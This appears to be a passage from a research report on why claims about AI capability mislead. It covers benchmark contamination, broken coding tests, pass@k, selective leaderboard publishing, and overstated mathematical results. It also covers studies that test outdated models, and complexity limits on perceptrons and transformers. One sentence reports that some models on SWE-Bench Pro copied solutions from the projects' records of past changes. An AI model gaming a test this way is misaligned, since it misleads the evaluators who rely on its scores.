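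The evidence that leaking is *accelerating* is weaker. The team did not compare earlier base models. For later stages of training, they compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Kimi K3 on 63 tasks graded by hidden tests. What appeared to be hidden grading rules came up in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 tasks and in K3's work on 1. The change is worrying, but it was found in only one company's models.

Reworded copies are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the copies.

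To measure the effect, the team trained models on data that included reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The copies made up about 4 in 10,000 items, close to the rate the team had found elsewhere in Olmo's data. Scores on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In related experiments with more copies, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. The models had apparently learned how to do this kind of test, and would have passed a check for memorized questions. However, the main model was small, and it scored close to chance on the similar benchmark used for comparison, so that benchmark might not have shown an improvement anyway.

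SWE-bench Verified had a contamination problem as well as broken tasks. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In its chain of thought for one task, the model recalled release notes describing a parameter that the hidden tests required but the bug report didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe a model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

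After the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew that recommendation. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and others accepted incomplete ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after the original recommendation, had already audited 100 tasks and found that the most common flaw was overly lenient tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

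If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most about 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. But broken tasks could account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points came from sound tasks, although copying may explain some of those.

### One try or fifty

Testers can get a failure or a success from the same model just by changing the number of attempts. The pass@$k$ formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, shows by how much. For a task on which the model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

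$$1-(1-0.05)^{50} = 1-0.95^{50} \approx 1-0.077 = 0.923$$

If a model fails a task 95% of the time, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure and may report that the model cannot do the task. Another tester who tries the same model 50 times has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one success, and may report that it can.

"Succeeds on about one attempt in 20" is better than a headline that says the model "can" or "cannot" do the task. If the headline must use one of those words, the choice should depend on whether the user can retry and recognize a correct answer. For a programmer with thorough tests, the model can do the task, though each success takes about 20 attempts. For a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose and can't check the answer, "cannot" is the safer summary. For someone assessing whether a model could help a hacker, "can" is right, because a hacker can retry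 and needs only one attack to work.

The formula also applies to collecting failures. A model that is right 95% of the time has the same 92% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 tries, so a user who keeps trying will nearly always get a mistake to screenshot.

An average success rate of 5% over a whole benchmark is harder to interpret. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, it will solve about 92% of them when given 50 attempts at each. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 5%. Testers therefore need to publish results for each task and say how many attempts they made. They should also say how they picked the winning attempt, because a tester with the answer key can find a correct answer that a user could not recognize.

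### Publishing the best score

Companies can do the same with whole models. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. It counted 27 private versions tested by Meta from January to March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

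Every Arena score depends partly on luck because it is based on a limited number of votes. When several equally good versions of a model are tested, the highest score is, on average, higher than the score of any one version picked in advance. The team demonstrated this on the site by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points each way, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and a company free to publish only the 1069 could have reported a higher score without having a better model.

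The advantage grows with the number of versions. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, and the highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean. A company that submitted 27 identical models could therefore expect its best score to be about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, and picking the better one is ordinary product development, so only part of the gain from private testing is illusory. Singh and colleagues had no access to Meta's private scores, so they can't say how much Llama 4 gained. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of those models appeared in few contests. They disclose this, and their test with identical copies is convincing regardless of their motives.

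A provider also learns from the prompts that Arena visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. A company with this model could truthfully announce that its win rate had doubled by reporting only the ArenaHard result.

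A company can benefit from dropping a benchmark as much as from choosing one. OpenAI gave good reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified, but it dropped the benchmark after the best score had risen only six points in six months. A reader comparing two announcements from the same company should check whether the later one still reports the benchmarks in the earlier one.

### Ten Erdős problems and 722 manuscripts

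Open problems in mathematics seem to avoid most of this, since nobody can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist, but somebody has to establish that each problem is still unsolved. Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and labels each one open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

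Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, that the post disappeared, and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5 (2025)*, in a section that Sellke co-wrote, described the result as locating published solutions to ten problems. This was a smaller capability than solving them, but a real one, since mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao saw literature search as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

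In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research (2026)* calls these problems low-hanging fruit. One had appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for choosing a Mathematical Olympiad team, while others, including number 728, were minor but open. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new, so it would not have caught the mistake of October 2025. *From Solvers to Research (2026)* reports a similar mix of results from researchers who used Google's Gemini to screen 700 Erdős problems labeled open. Gemini addressed 13 of them, with five solutions that seemed new and eight that were already in the literature.

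On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The next day the company withdrew three of them because a sign error undermined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. It also revised 14 others.

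Those three are 0.4% of the release, whereas the 2025 announcement was wrong about all ten problems. The number of errors will probably rise. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects some of the remaining proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, though he thinks most will turn out to be correct or fixable. The checked proofs are enough to show that AI can solve research problems.

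The published results don't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that isn't quite a success rate, since the company may have left out correct answers to lesser questions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. *Bolzano (2026)*, which describes another system for finding proofs, at least reports the number of attempts. The system made 3,800, which produced a few hundred solutions that its developers sent to the researchers whose papers posed the problems. A mathematician deciding whether to give a model a particular problem would learn more from a list of failures than from another successful proof.

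## How results from old models become claims about current AI

By the time a paper about an LLM's failures comes out, a better model is usually available, but other authors may cite the paper for years. GPT-4 had trouble with four-digit multiplication in early 2023, and that finding is still true of that version of the model. It becomes misleading when someone restates it as "LLMs have trouble with four-digit multiplication."

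### Old failures in new papers

In 2021, Bowman probably gave the first full account of how results from old models become claims about current AI. His clearest example starts with a 2017 attack by Jia and Liang on reading-comprehension systems. Their program added text to the passages in SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. The added text fooled many of the best systems of the time but not people. ReasoNet, the best of the systems they attacked, scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered versions.

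Later systems learned from large amounts of general text, a step called pretraining, before training on a particular task. One of them, XLNet, scored 89 on the original questions in 2019 and 69 on the altered ones. It fell 31 points short of a perfect score on the altered questions, about half of ReasoNet's 61-point shortfall. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper by Linzen cited the 2017 attack as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers.

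Linzen had a point, since XLNet still lost 20 points when the passages changed. But readers couldn't tell from his sentence that the weakness had shrunk. Bowman knew of no results on this test for the best models of 2021, which suggests that few people had checked.

Researchers also keep studying models long after better ones come out. BERT, a language model released in late 2018, was a favorite subject. In Bowman's random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median delay between a model's release and the paper analyzing it was nearly three years. Some delay is reasonable, because careful analysis takes time and researchers want to reproduce reported effects. But several newer models worked with almost the same code, and switching to them could change the conclusion.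 On a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. People reading about a topic will find the newest models' successes alongside the failures of much older ones, and may decide that the successes aren't real.

A philosophical argument can also turn into a claim about performance. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". The argument works if meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, since a program that sees only text has no access to anything else. On this definition, a translation program could build a detailed internal model of the world, use it to translate well, and still have no access to meaning. So the argument has no implications for scores on text-only tasks. But Utama and colleagues cited it to support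 the claim that language models do well by exploiting biased patterns in the data. Jang and Lukasiewicz stated the argument correctly, then used it to motivate a new regularization technique, an adjustment to training. Their model would still learn only from text, so if Bender and Koller are right, the technique can't give it access to meaning.

Bowman proposed that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current model in that area, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or a similar one, as with adversarially collected test sets. He deliberately left out successes because developers try to make each new model repeat the last one's successes and avoid its failures. An old success is therefore more likely to hold today than an old failure. His reasoning seems right for most abilities, though a contaminated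 benchmark can make successive generations of models falsely appear to succeed.

Except for the BERT sample, Bowman picked his examples, so they can't show how common the problem is.

### How far behind the tested models are

Gringras and Salahshoor tried to measure this in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". An LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested at least one named LLM on an applied task, such as diagnosis or programming, and reported a numerical result. In two OpenAlex topics where they checked the search's coverage, it had found roughly 60% of the relevant papers, though the missing ones did not seem to test newer models.

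For each paper, they calculated the capability gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}(\text{best model available at the time of the test}) - \text{ECI}(\text{best model the paper tested})$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 20 points below GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Counting only the best model in each paper favors the papers, because a study that mostly used GPT-3.5 is treated as a GPT-4 study if it includes a brief comparison with GPT-4.

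Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap between the tested model and the frontier model could be calculated, the median gap was 10.45 points. Successive generations of the same line of models differ by about 12 points on average, so the typical paper tested a model almost a generation behind. About 17% of papers tested the frontier model. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most commonly tested model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

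The gap between the frontier and the models in papers grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers improved roughly two-thirds as fast. The growth was very uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. GPT-3.5 was the most common choice in 2023 even though GPT-4 was available. The gap probably shrank in 2024 because many researchers had moved to GPT-4 before much better models arrived. Because the median varied so much, a linear trend is a poor way to predict the gap in 2027.

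All these figures depend on when researchers ran their tests, and most don't report it. Of 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could search for a date, only 877 (18.4%) gave one. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model came out if that was later:

$$t_{\text{test}} = \max\left(t_{\text{publication}} - 180 \text{ days},\; t_{\text{model release}}\right)$$

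Suppose a paper from September 2023 tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That version didn't exist 180 days before the paper, in March, so the formula uses June instead. GPT-4 was the best model in June, and the gap between the two models is 12.63 points.

They also recalculated the median under other assumptions, including several about papers whose authors wrote only "ChatGPT" without giving a version.

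| Assumption | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Test took place 180 days before publication (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| Test took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test took place 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" means the version that users probably had at the time | 9.01 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best OpenAI model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
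| Leave out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |

The 746 papers with a usable test date have a median gap of only 3.52. These papers may be unusual, since medical researchers, for example, give dates far more often than researchers who study coding. But 180 days is probably also too short for many journal articles, because it approximates the time from submission to publication and leaves out the time between running a test and submitting the paper. If the whole process takes about a year, the median falls to 3.83, close to the figure for papers with dates.

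The gap on the day of the test is the right one for judging whether researchers chose outdated models, and it may well be nearer 4 points than 10. Someone who reads a new paper to find out what AI can do now should look at the gap on the day of publication, which is around 15 points.

The papers that mention only "ChatGPT" add more uncertainty. In the main analysis, Gringras and Salahshoor treated 1,897 of them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then checked 189 whose full text named the model, and found that this assumption had overstated the gap in 119 and understated it in none. Correcting the 189 left the overall median unchanged, but most of the 1,897 remain unchecked. But the assumption that gives 2.21 is clearly too favorable, because 46 of the 75 such papers with tests after GPT-4o came out had used an older model. The median gap is positive under every assumption, but "almost a generation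 behind" is one estimate in a wide range.

### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims. DeepSeek labeled each conclusion as about the tested models or about AI in general, and two people labeled a sample by hand. DeepSeek had missed about a quarter of the class-level claims in the sample, so the researchers corrected its raw figure of about 42% upward. Using only one person's labels would have given 50.2%, and using only the other's would have given 58.6%. The odds that an abstract makes a class-level claim rose by 23% with each year of publication.

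A class-level claim can be correct. A conclusion about LLMs in general has good support if it comes from the best models of several developers and very little if it comes from one old model, but the labels do not distinguish the two. The audit also has a stricter measure for fields such as medicine and law, where a comparison with people would be expected. In 8.9% of papers in these fields, the tested model was at least 12 points behind, the authors used a basic setup or omitted key settings, and they both drew a class-level conclusion and did not compare the model with people. The share rises to 36.8% if only one of the last two conditions has to be met.

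*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) shows how a paper can invite overgeneralization even when its author is candid about its limits. The study is based on eight proofs and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its author explains that stronger systems such as GPT 5.2 Pro were not available to them, and fairly concludes only that certain kinds of mistake are real. But the title refers to "Large Language Models", so someone who cites the paper from its title will apply findings from eight proofs and a lightweight model to the whole class. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts four months after the paper appeared.

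A model's name doesn't fully identify what was tested, because the same model can perform very differently with reasoning on or off. Among papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was on.

### Do negative papers test weaker models?

A suspicious reader might think that researchers who want to show AI failing choose weak models to do it. If so, papers with negative conclusions should have larger capability gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor included this prediction in their registered analysis plan and tested it on 12,660 papers with a regression:

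$$\text{gap} = \beta \cdot \text{negative} + \text{effects of field, year and journal} + \text{error}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average difference between negative and positive papers after allowing for field, year and journal. The full model has separate terms for the other two kinds of conclusion. They estimated $\beta$ at −0.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The prediction failed, because negative papers had tested slightly stronger models, if anything, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

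The interval excludes any average difference above 0.20 points, which is tiny next to the 12 points of a model generation, so the lack of statistical significance doesn't just mean the study was too small. Taken at face value, this rules out the idea that negative papers as a whole depend on weaker models.

There are some reasons for caution. DeepSeek's labels for positive and negative conclusions agreed with the human labels a little less than the plan required, and random labeling errors would make a real difference look smaller. Gringras and Salahshoor also left out a planned control for the authors' affiliations, which might have accounted for who could afford better models. The average also combines opposite results. In journals, negative papers tested models 0.90 points further behind the frontier than positive papers did, while on arXiv they tested models 1.72 points closer to it.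 Both results come from 14 versions of the analysis, with no correction for running so many, so the journal result could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is less than a tenth of a generation.

The test also covers only the choice of model. Researchers who expect a failure might put less effort into prompts and tools, and reporters might prefer the negative papers, but $\beta$ would not capture either effect.

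Old results distort the picture of current AI more when they report failures than when they report successes, even if the models tested are equally far behind current ones. If a new model can do nearly everything its predecessor could, the old successes still hold, but the new model may have overcome the old failures. This is why Bowman's rule covers only failures. The literature can therefore make current AI look weaker than it is, even if researchers show no bias in choosing which models to test.

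### Medical trials and slow publication

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 whose title or abstract named a model they could date, they counted the quarters between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 (about eighteen months).

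Part of that rise is automatic, because a model that gets no further updates grows one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if researchers had stuck with the 2023 mix of models, the average delay would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. Switching to newer models therefore offset

$$1 - \frac{0.329}{0.753} \approx 56\%$$

of the aging. Medical researchers did update their choice of models, but only a little over half as fast as they would have needed to in order to keep the delay constant.

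Randomized controlled trials, which doctors usually trust most, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Among the trials that named a model, 62% tested a family that its developer no longer updates, compared with 16% of preprints. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at families that still get updates, trials were no further behind than other studies. They attribute the lag to which models researchers choose, not to how long trials take.

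The data don't really support that conclusion. The comparison includes only 22 trials, and its measure of delay makes a difference hard to find. It dates each model by the latest release in its family at the time of publication, whichever version the researchers used. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and a preprint that tested it last month therefore get the same delay if both come out in the same quarter. A team that picked the current version of ChatGPT in early 2023 and spent two years on a trial counts as having chosen a discontinued model. Slow research may well be a large part of the explanation.

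This audit and *Frontier Lag* both find that the delay is growing, using different measures and databases. But they may share an error because both group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5. A 2026 paper that mentions only "ChatGPT" will look very outdated in either audit, even if it used a recent version.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined a much smaller set of 40 papers from July 2025 to July 2026. The newest model in each paper had a median age of 281 days at publication (395 for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Thirty-five of the papers included at least one model family that already had a newer version, and only three clearly included any tests rerun on a successor. Iacono chose the papers for variety, coded them alone and wrote the study in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so these figures are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Some individual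 cases are still informative. One journal article appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 had newest models between 455 and 722 days old. Faster publication would shorten the delay, but the evidence would still be dated if the study started with an old model.

### What an old failure can still show

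The gaps found in these audits don't show that any particular conclusion is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor say they can't tell from their data whether a paper's result would change with a better model. Old models also stay in use, so a hospital that still runs GPT-4o needs studies of GPT-4o.

Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from "claim currency", his term for how well a conclusion holds after models and tools change. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do something go out of date quickly. Findings about whether students trust a chatbot, or how a clinic fits one into its work, may last much longer. A 500-day-old study can therefore be useless on one question and still be the best evidence on another.

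In March 2026, Reiter argued in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that there is no point in knowing whether an obsolete version of GPT beat an obsolete version of Gemini. He finds the best score that any model reached more useful, because it shows how close a task was to being solved. He is most interested in failures that all the tested models share, which may indicate a fundamental limitation of current LLM technology.

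His example is an Oxford study in which members of the public role-played medical scenarios and asked an LLM for advice. Users identified at least one relevant condition between 34% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. A control group that could use a search engine but not an LLM did so 55% to 67% of the time. All the models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. The models had enough medical knowledge but had trouble getting the relevant information from ordinary users.

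The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose objected that it covered only these models, when OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the percentages apply to current models. It is a weaker reason to doubt the finding about communication, which held for three models from three companies and fits the results of the prize-winning paper on multi-turn conversations. A newer model might still ask better questions, but only a new test can show whether it does. Reiter agrees that GPT-5.4 might do better but wants solid data before anyone claims that it does.

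Such studies may still be worth publishing when they are late. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that without peer-reviewed research, the only checks on AI systems would be inside the companies that build them. A late result from independent researchers may be the only one available on a harm that the developer does not want to study.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) is close to the kind of study that Reiter recommends. It lists the versions and reasoning settings of the models tested, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and reports that models from all four companies sometimes failed to use knowledge they had shown on a separate question. Gemini had helped write some of the questions, which could have affected its score, so the paper bases its conclusion on the shared failure rather than on which model did best. It also notes that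 some of the answers may change over time and recommends rechecking them before reusing the questions on much later models.

A failure shared by several models is better evidence than a single model's failure, but it doesn't show a fundamental limit. Jia and Liang's attack fooled many of the best systems of 2017, so it would have passed Reiter's test, yet within two years pretraining had halved the errors. Models from the same period use similar designs, data and training methods, and the "Artificial Hivemind" paper found that they often give similar answers. Four models failing together are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. They show a weakness in the methods of the time, and a claim about the next generation needs either a reason to expect that weakness to persist or a new test.

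*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats, on five newer models, a 2024 study of package hallucinations, in which a model writing code refers to software packages that don't exist. An attacker can create a harmful package under the invented name and wait for someone to install it. The paper finds a narrower range of error rates but a continuing risk. It reports the exact model versions, the reasoning settings and the week in April 2026 when the tests were run. It calls all five models "frontier", although one is GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting. Readers can correct for that because the paper reports the setting. The result is good evidence that the problem persisted in models many programmers could use in early 2026, but weaker evidence about the most capable systems of the time.

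### Stating the model and the date

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of claim it makes (about the frontier, models in ordinary use, or one tier of models), or, for models with that option, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. A separate specification for the same checklist gives different grounds for rejection, namely a missing model version or test date, and they haven't reconciled the two. The test date seems worth requiring, since its absence from most papers is the main reason their own median could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

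Journals already have several checklists for medical AI studies, but studies still leave out details about the models they tested. One checklist, CONSORT-AI, has included the algorithm's version since 2020. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail for only half of the randomized trials that named a model. They concluded that nobody can tell which system the other half tested, but they had searched only titles and abstracts. Ko and colleagues, whose audit Gringras and Salahshoor cite, examined 159 medical LLM papers in leading journals and found the model version in 96.9% of them. Only 50.9% gave the date when the researchers had queried the model, and 6.3% stated whether it had access to the web. Authors in good journals usually do name the version, but not in the parts of the paper that most people read.

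An article in Times Higher Education argues that researchers who study generative AI should put the date of data collection in the title or abstract, where a casual reader will see it. Someone who reads only the abstract will miss a date in the methods section, and a date there didn't stop Linzen from applying a 2017 result to the systems of 2020.

Iacono recommends including the model's name and the query date in the claim itself. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will be as true in ten years as it is now, whereas "Large language models achieve 68%" describes a changing group of systems and may be false by the time anyone reads it. Adding the date takes no extra work, and the date is more likely to be copied with the result than a caveat in another paragraph. Anyone citing the paper would have to remove the date deliberately to turn the result into a claim about current AI.

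Other proposals involve new work. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest trials that let researchers replace the model partway through, though this would make it harder to tell which model caused an effect. Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access to the best models, which could help academics who test older models because those are cheap or free. Iacono proposes that authors add a short note when a journal accepts their paper, listing the models released since their tests and the conclusions those models might affect. For important claims that are likely to change, authors would also choose a small set of difficult or safety-critical cases in advance and rerun them on a newer model. They would publish the new results alongside the originals, even if the conclusion no longer held.

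Rerunning a few cases takes much less work than repeating a study, and it would have been useful for most of the 40 papers in Iacono's audit. Nobody knows yet how well a small rerun predicts the result of a full one. The cases would also need careful selection. If researchers reran only the questions that the old model got wrong, any change would look like progress, and they would miss tasks where the new model did worse.

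## Impossibility theorems and the assumptions that headlines drop

Impossibility theorems appeal to people who want a lasting verdict on AI, because a correct theorem stays correct, while benchmark results can become outdated as models improve. They have this appeal even when their assumptions don't fit the systems people use. Papers that prove these theorems often list exceptions, but headlines tend to leave them out.

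### *Perceptrons* and the XOR problem

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network. Its basic part is a linear threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on such machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

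The best-known example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would have to meet four conditions, one for each pair of inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}(0,0)&:\ 0\le\theta \qquad & (1,0)&:\ w_1>\theta\\ (0,1)&:\ w_2>\theta \qquad & (1,1)&:\ w_1+w_2\le\theta\end{aligned}$$

Adding the conditions for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1+w_2>\theta$, which contradicts the condition for $(1,1)$. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

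XOR is the two-input case of parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd. Minsky and Papert's more general result covers machines with a first stage of detectors. Each detector can compute any function of a subset of the $n$ inputs, and one threshold unit then combines the detectors' weighted outputs. Such a machine can compute parity only if at least one detector takes all $n$ inputs.

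The proof uses the fact that parity depends only on $m$, the number of 1s. Averaging the weighted sum over every reordering of the inputs therefore leaves all the answers correct. If each detector depends on at most $k$ inputs, the averaged sum is a polynomial in $m$ of degree at most $k$. This polynomial must cross the threshold each time $m$ rises by one from 0 to $n$, or $n$ times in all. It can cross at most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

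The impossibility result depends on the assumption that a single unit makes the decision from detectors with a limited view. A network with another layer of units can easily solve XOR. One unit detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both are 1", and a third outputs 1 when only the first of these is on. Researchers in 1969 knew that layered networks could do this, but they had no good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert gave their opinion, without proof, that extensions of the perceptron would be "sterile".

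Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the popular story that the book *Perceptrons* proved neural networks were a dead end and stopped research on them until the 1980s. Olazaran argues that the "official" reading, that neural networks had to be abandoned, came from the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach based on explicit rules. Symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities, and this reading helped justify its position. Neural network researchers disagreed about what the proofs implied, and people rewrote the official history again after the revival of the late 1980s.

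His earlier study, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), describes separately how the controversy ended for Rosenblatt, for Bernard Widrow's group and for a group at the research institute SRI. It also treats training multilayer networks as the problem that held back the whole field. Both points count against the idea that one book stopped everyone at once. Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale, though he admitted he was not a neutral observer. The book probably did discourage some researchers and funders, and a historical study can't show how much work would have continued without it. But the theorems alone were not a reason to give up on networks with more layers.

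### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Parity came up again half a century later, in theorems about transformers. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs the input through a fixed number of layers, a process called a forward pass. A longer prompt gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of consecutive steps in a pass stays the same.

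Theorists describe this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of threshold units, much like Rosenblatt's, if the number of units grows only polynomially with input length. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved a bound of this kind for transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

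*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a tighter limit for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. In one pass, these can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates. Complexity theorists proved in the early 1980s that AC⁰ does not include parity, the problem of telling whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. So no such transformer can solve parity in one pass for strings of every length, though a large enough one could still be right about every string up to some length.

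A chain of thought makes parity easy. The model goes through the string and writes "odd" or "even" after each digit. For 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes odd, odd, even, odd. At each step it needs only the next digit and the last word it wrote, so each pass takes little computation.

The same paper proves more generally that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can use $T$ steps of chain of thought to solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. The earlier chain-of-thought proof by Haotian Ye and others covered arithmetic problems and linear equations that such transformers could not solve directly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) credits that proof to Feng and colleagues.

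In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of chain-of-thought steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the model can solve only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, according to *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024). If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, a transformer can simulate any computer program. In the usual proof, the model writes down the simulated machine's state and memory as it goes, so the text serves as the memory that the layers lack.

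These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and a polynomial number of steps can still be too many to run in practice. Some claims about what one pass can't do also depend on an unproved conjecture, that the larger classes are more powerful than TC⁰, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes as "believed". The parity result for fixed-bit transformers doesn't depend on that conjecture.

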